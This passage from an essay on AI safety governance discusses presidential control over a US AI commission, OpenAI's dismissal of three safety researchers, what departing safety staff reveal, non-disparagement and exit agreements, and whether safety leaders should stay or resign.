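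The court also didn't decide whether Congress can still protect "inferior officers", whom the head of a department appoints and a more senior official supervises, from removal. The director of the US testing centre may be one, but the question has no practical effect on the post for now, because neither current law nor the House draft on the centre restricts the director's removal. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, predicted "chaos" as lower courts worked through the questions the majority had left open.

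The Congressional Research Service says Congress could also limit presidential control by requiring Senate approval for more appointments, or by requiring a quorum or a supermajority before a commission can act. On a five-member AI commission with at most three members from the president's party, requiring four votes to weaken a safety requirement would give the other party a veto. A quorum requirement is riskier, because a president who wanted the commission to do nothing could dismiss enough members to leave it without a quorum.

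*Slaughter* concerns US federal officials, not state, British or European ones. It doesn't prevent OpenAI or Anthropic from promising in their own rules to dismiss a safety leader only for cause.

#### A stated reason that nobody can check

Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. It said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. They said this was a pretext and that the company was punishing them for speaking out or for working with outside researchers. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that two of the three had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, the outside groups that examined it. He said the company gave him its reasons only verbally and without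 details. Wang said the company faulted her for opening an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to it for work and the IT department had failed to revoke that access.

None of the three fired safety researchers had authority over releases, so the five tests fit only loosely, but they supplied information to people who did and to outsiders. They addressed their open letter to OpenAI's directors, the board's safety committee and the Safety Advisory Group, among others, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations, that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what they described, and that it never dismisses people for raising concerns.

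Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, but in November the company signed an agreement for METR to carry out two assessments. The agreement counts against the idea that OpenAI wanted to get rid of outside evaluators, though it doesn't show whether the company treated the three researchers fairly.

A for-cause rule wouldn't have settled the matter either, because mishandling secrets is a valid cause. Someone independent has to check whether the stated cause is true and whether the company punishes other staff for the same thing. A board committee could do this by reading the investigation file before a dismissal from a safety team takes effect. If Wang's account is right, the file should contain her request to have the access removed.

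### What a resignation reveals

People who leave safety posts have often worked with models that nobody outside the organisation has seen, but their statements vary widely in how much they reveal.

When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. A director could quickly check the complaint about computing power, because OpenAI had publicly promised the team a fifth of its computing power and kept records of what each team used. Mrinank Sharma's letter on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 was much more general. He described a world in danger from several connected crises, not only from AI, and wrote about how hard it is to act on one's values. The letter is evidence of how one senior researcher felt about his work, but it gives a board almost nothing to investigate.

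Jacob Coxon, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused both companies of playing with people's lives (Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*). His view is useful because few people have worked at both, and because he criticised even the company with the more cautious reputation. David Robinson, who left OpenAI soon afterwards, said that before developers build systems far beyond today's, they need new science to make sure more advanced models make safe decisions.

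Someone assessing a departing leader's statement should ask what the leader could have known, what they gave up by speaking, and whether any of it can be checked. A critic who gives up money to speak is more credible than one who is about to join a competitor. Several people who leave separately and report the same fault are more convincing than several who sign one letter, if they didn't agree on their accounts beforehand.

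If everyone who leaves a company has to promise never to criticise it, none of them will do so in public, whether the company is careful or reckless. Their silence is therefore not evidence of either.

#### Exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit contracts included a non-disparagement term, a promise not to criticise the company. Vox reported that month that departing staff who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. When a private company's share price is rising quickly, those shares can be worth far more than a leaver's savings. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign even though he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. Few people would make that choice, so the contracts probably suppressed criticism, though nobody can now count how much.

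The Decoder reported that Altman said he hadn't known about the clauses, although he had signed documents that allowed them. OpenAI dropped the terms for departing staff, told former staff it would not enforce the old ones, and said it would not cancel earned shares. The following month, current and former staff published an open letter asking all AI companies to stop using broad confidentiality agreements against whistleblowers. Five former OpenAI researchers signed by name, and several current employees signed anonymously for fear of reprisals (OODA Loop's *How calls for AI safety could wind up helping heavyweights like OpenAI* (2024)).

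California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further, but only for staff who manage the most severe risks. It forbids developers to use contracts or retaliation to stop these employees from reporting serious dangers to the authorities or to certain managers, but it doesn't protect them if they go to the press.

Even without a non-disparagement clause, former employees may stay quiet about a developer because they worry that it will leave them out of its next sale of employee shares. To remove that worry, the developer can promise in writing to offer former employees the same terms as current staff, whatever they have said about it.

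Confidentiality terms can legitimately stop a departing employee from publishing model weights or instructions for an attack. They should still let her describe a safety failure to a regulator, and say in public that she thinks the company is careless, without asking permission or losing money.

#### Exit interviews with the board

A member of the board's safety committee could interview everyone who leaves a safety team, rather than wait for a public letter. The interview would take place without executives present and after the company has settled the leaver's final pay. The director would ask each person which decisions she disagreed with, whom she told, what answer she got, and what the board doesn't know. A second conversation six months later might be franker if she has a new job by then and no longer needs a reference.

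A single exit interview will sometimes mislead, because some leavers are angry and others want to stay on good terms, so the value comes from comparing interviews. If four people in two years name the same skipped test, the committee has a specific claim to check, and none of the four has to accuse anyone in public. People will evidently tell a board things in private that they won't defend in front of colleagues. In 2023, OpenAI's directors learned about problems with Altman from Murati and Sutskever, who both later signed the letter supporting him.

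### Staying to influence or leaving to warn

A safety leader who thinks her company is taking too much risk can stay and argue, or leave and say why. Which is better depends on who would replace her. Suppose she can change one release decision in ten, her likely successor would change one in twenty, and the company makes four such decisions a year. Over a year she has a 34% chance of changing at least one, against 19% for her successor. Staying therefore raises the chance by only about 15 percentage points. Leaving is better if her warning has more than a 15% chance of achieving something equally valuable. If executives have stopped listening to her, staying achieves nothing, and her presence may reassure outsiders who should be worried.

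A leader who stays can still leave later with more information, but leaving becomes harder in ways that are difficult to notice from inside. Each approval she signs gives her another decision to defend, and each month she gains more shares that she would be reluctant to risk. If she plans to leave "if things get worse", she may keep changing what she counts as worse.

The number of people who act together matters as well. In November 2023, about 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave together and got a board decision reversed within days. During 2024, roughly half of the company's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence left, but separately. Kokotajlo described them to Fortune (2024) as "people sort of individually giving up", and their departures had no comparable effect. Coordination was not the only difference between the two groups. The 700 included nearly everyone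 who built and sold the product, while the safety staff who left numbered about 14, few enough for the company to do without. Still, they would have been harder to ignore if they had all given the board the same written demand before any of them resigned.

Staff can also speak out together without leaving. In July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced models. By mid-September, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had endorsed slowing down. The letter may have influenced them, but the attack may have too.

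A safety leader can guard against gradually lowering her standards by writing down, when she takes the job, what would make her resign. Reasonable conditions include an order to certify a test that nobody ran, or the loss of her direct access to the board. She should give a copy to someone outside the company who will ask her about it every few months. If one of the conditions is met, she should send the board a written objection with a short deadline for an answer before she leaves, so the directors can't later say they didn't know.
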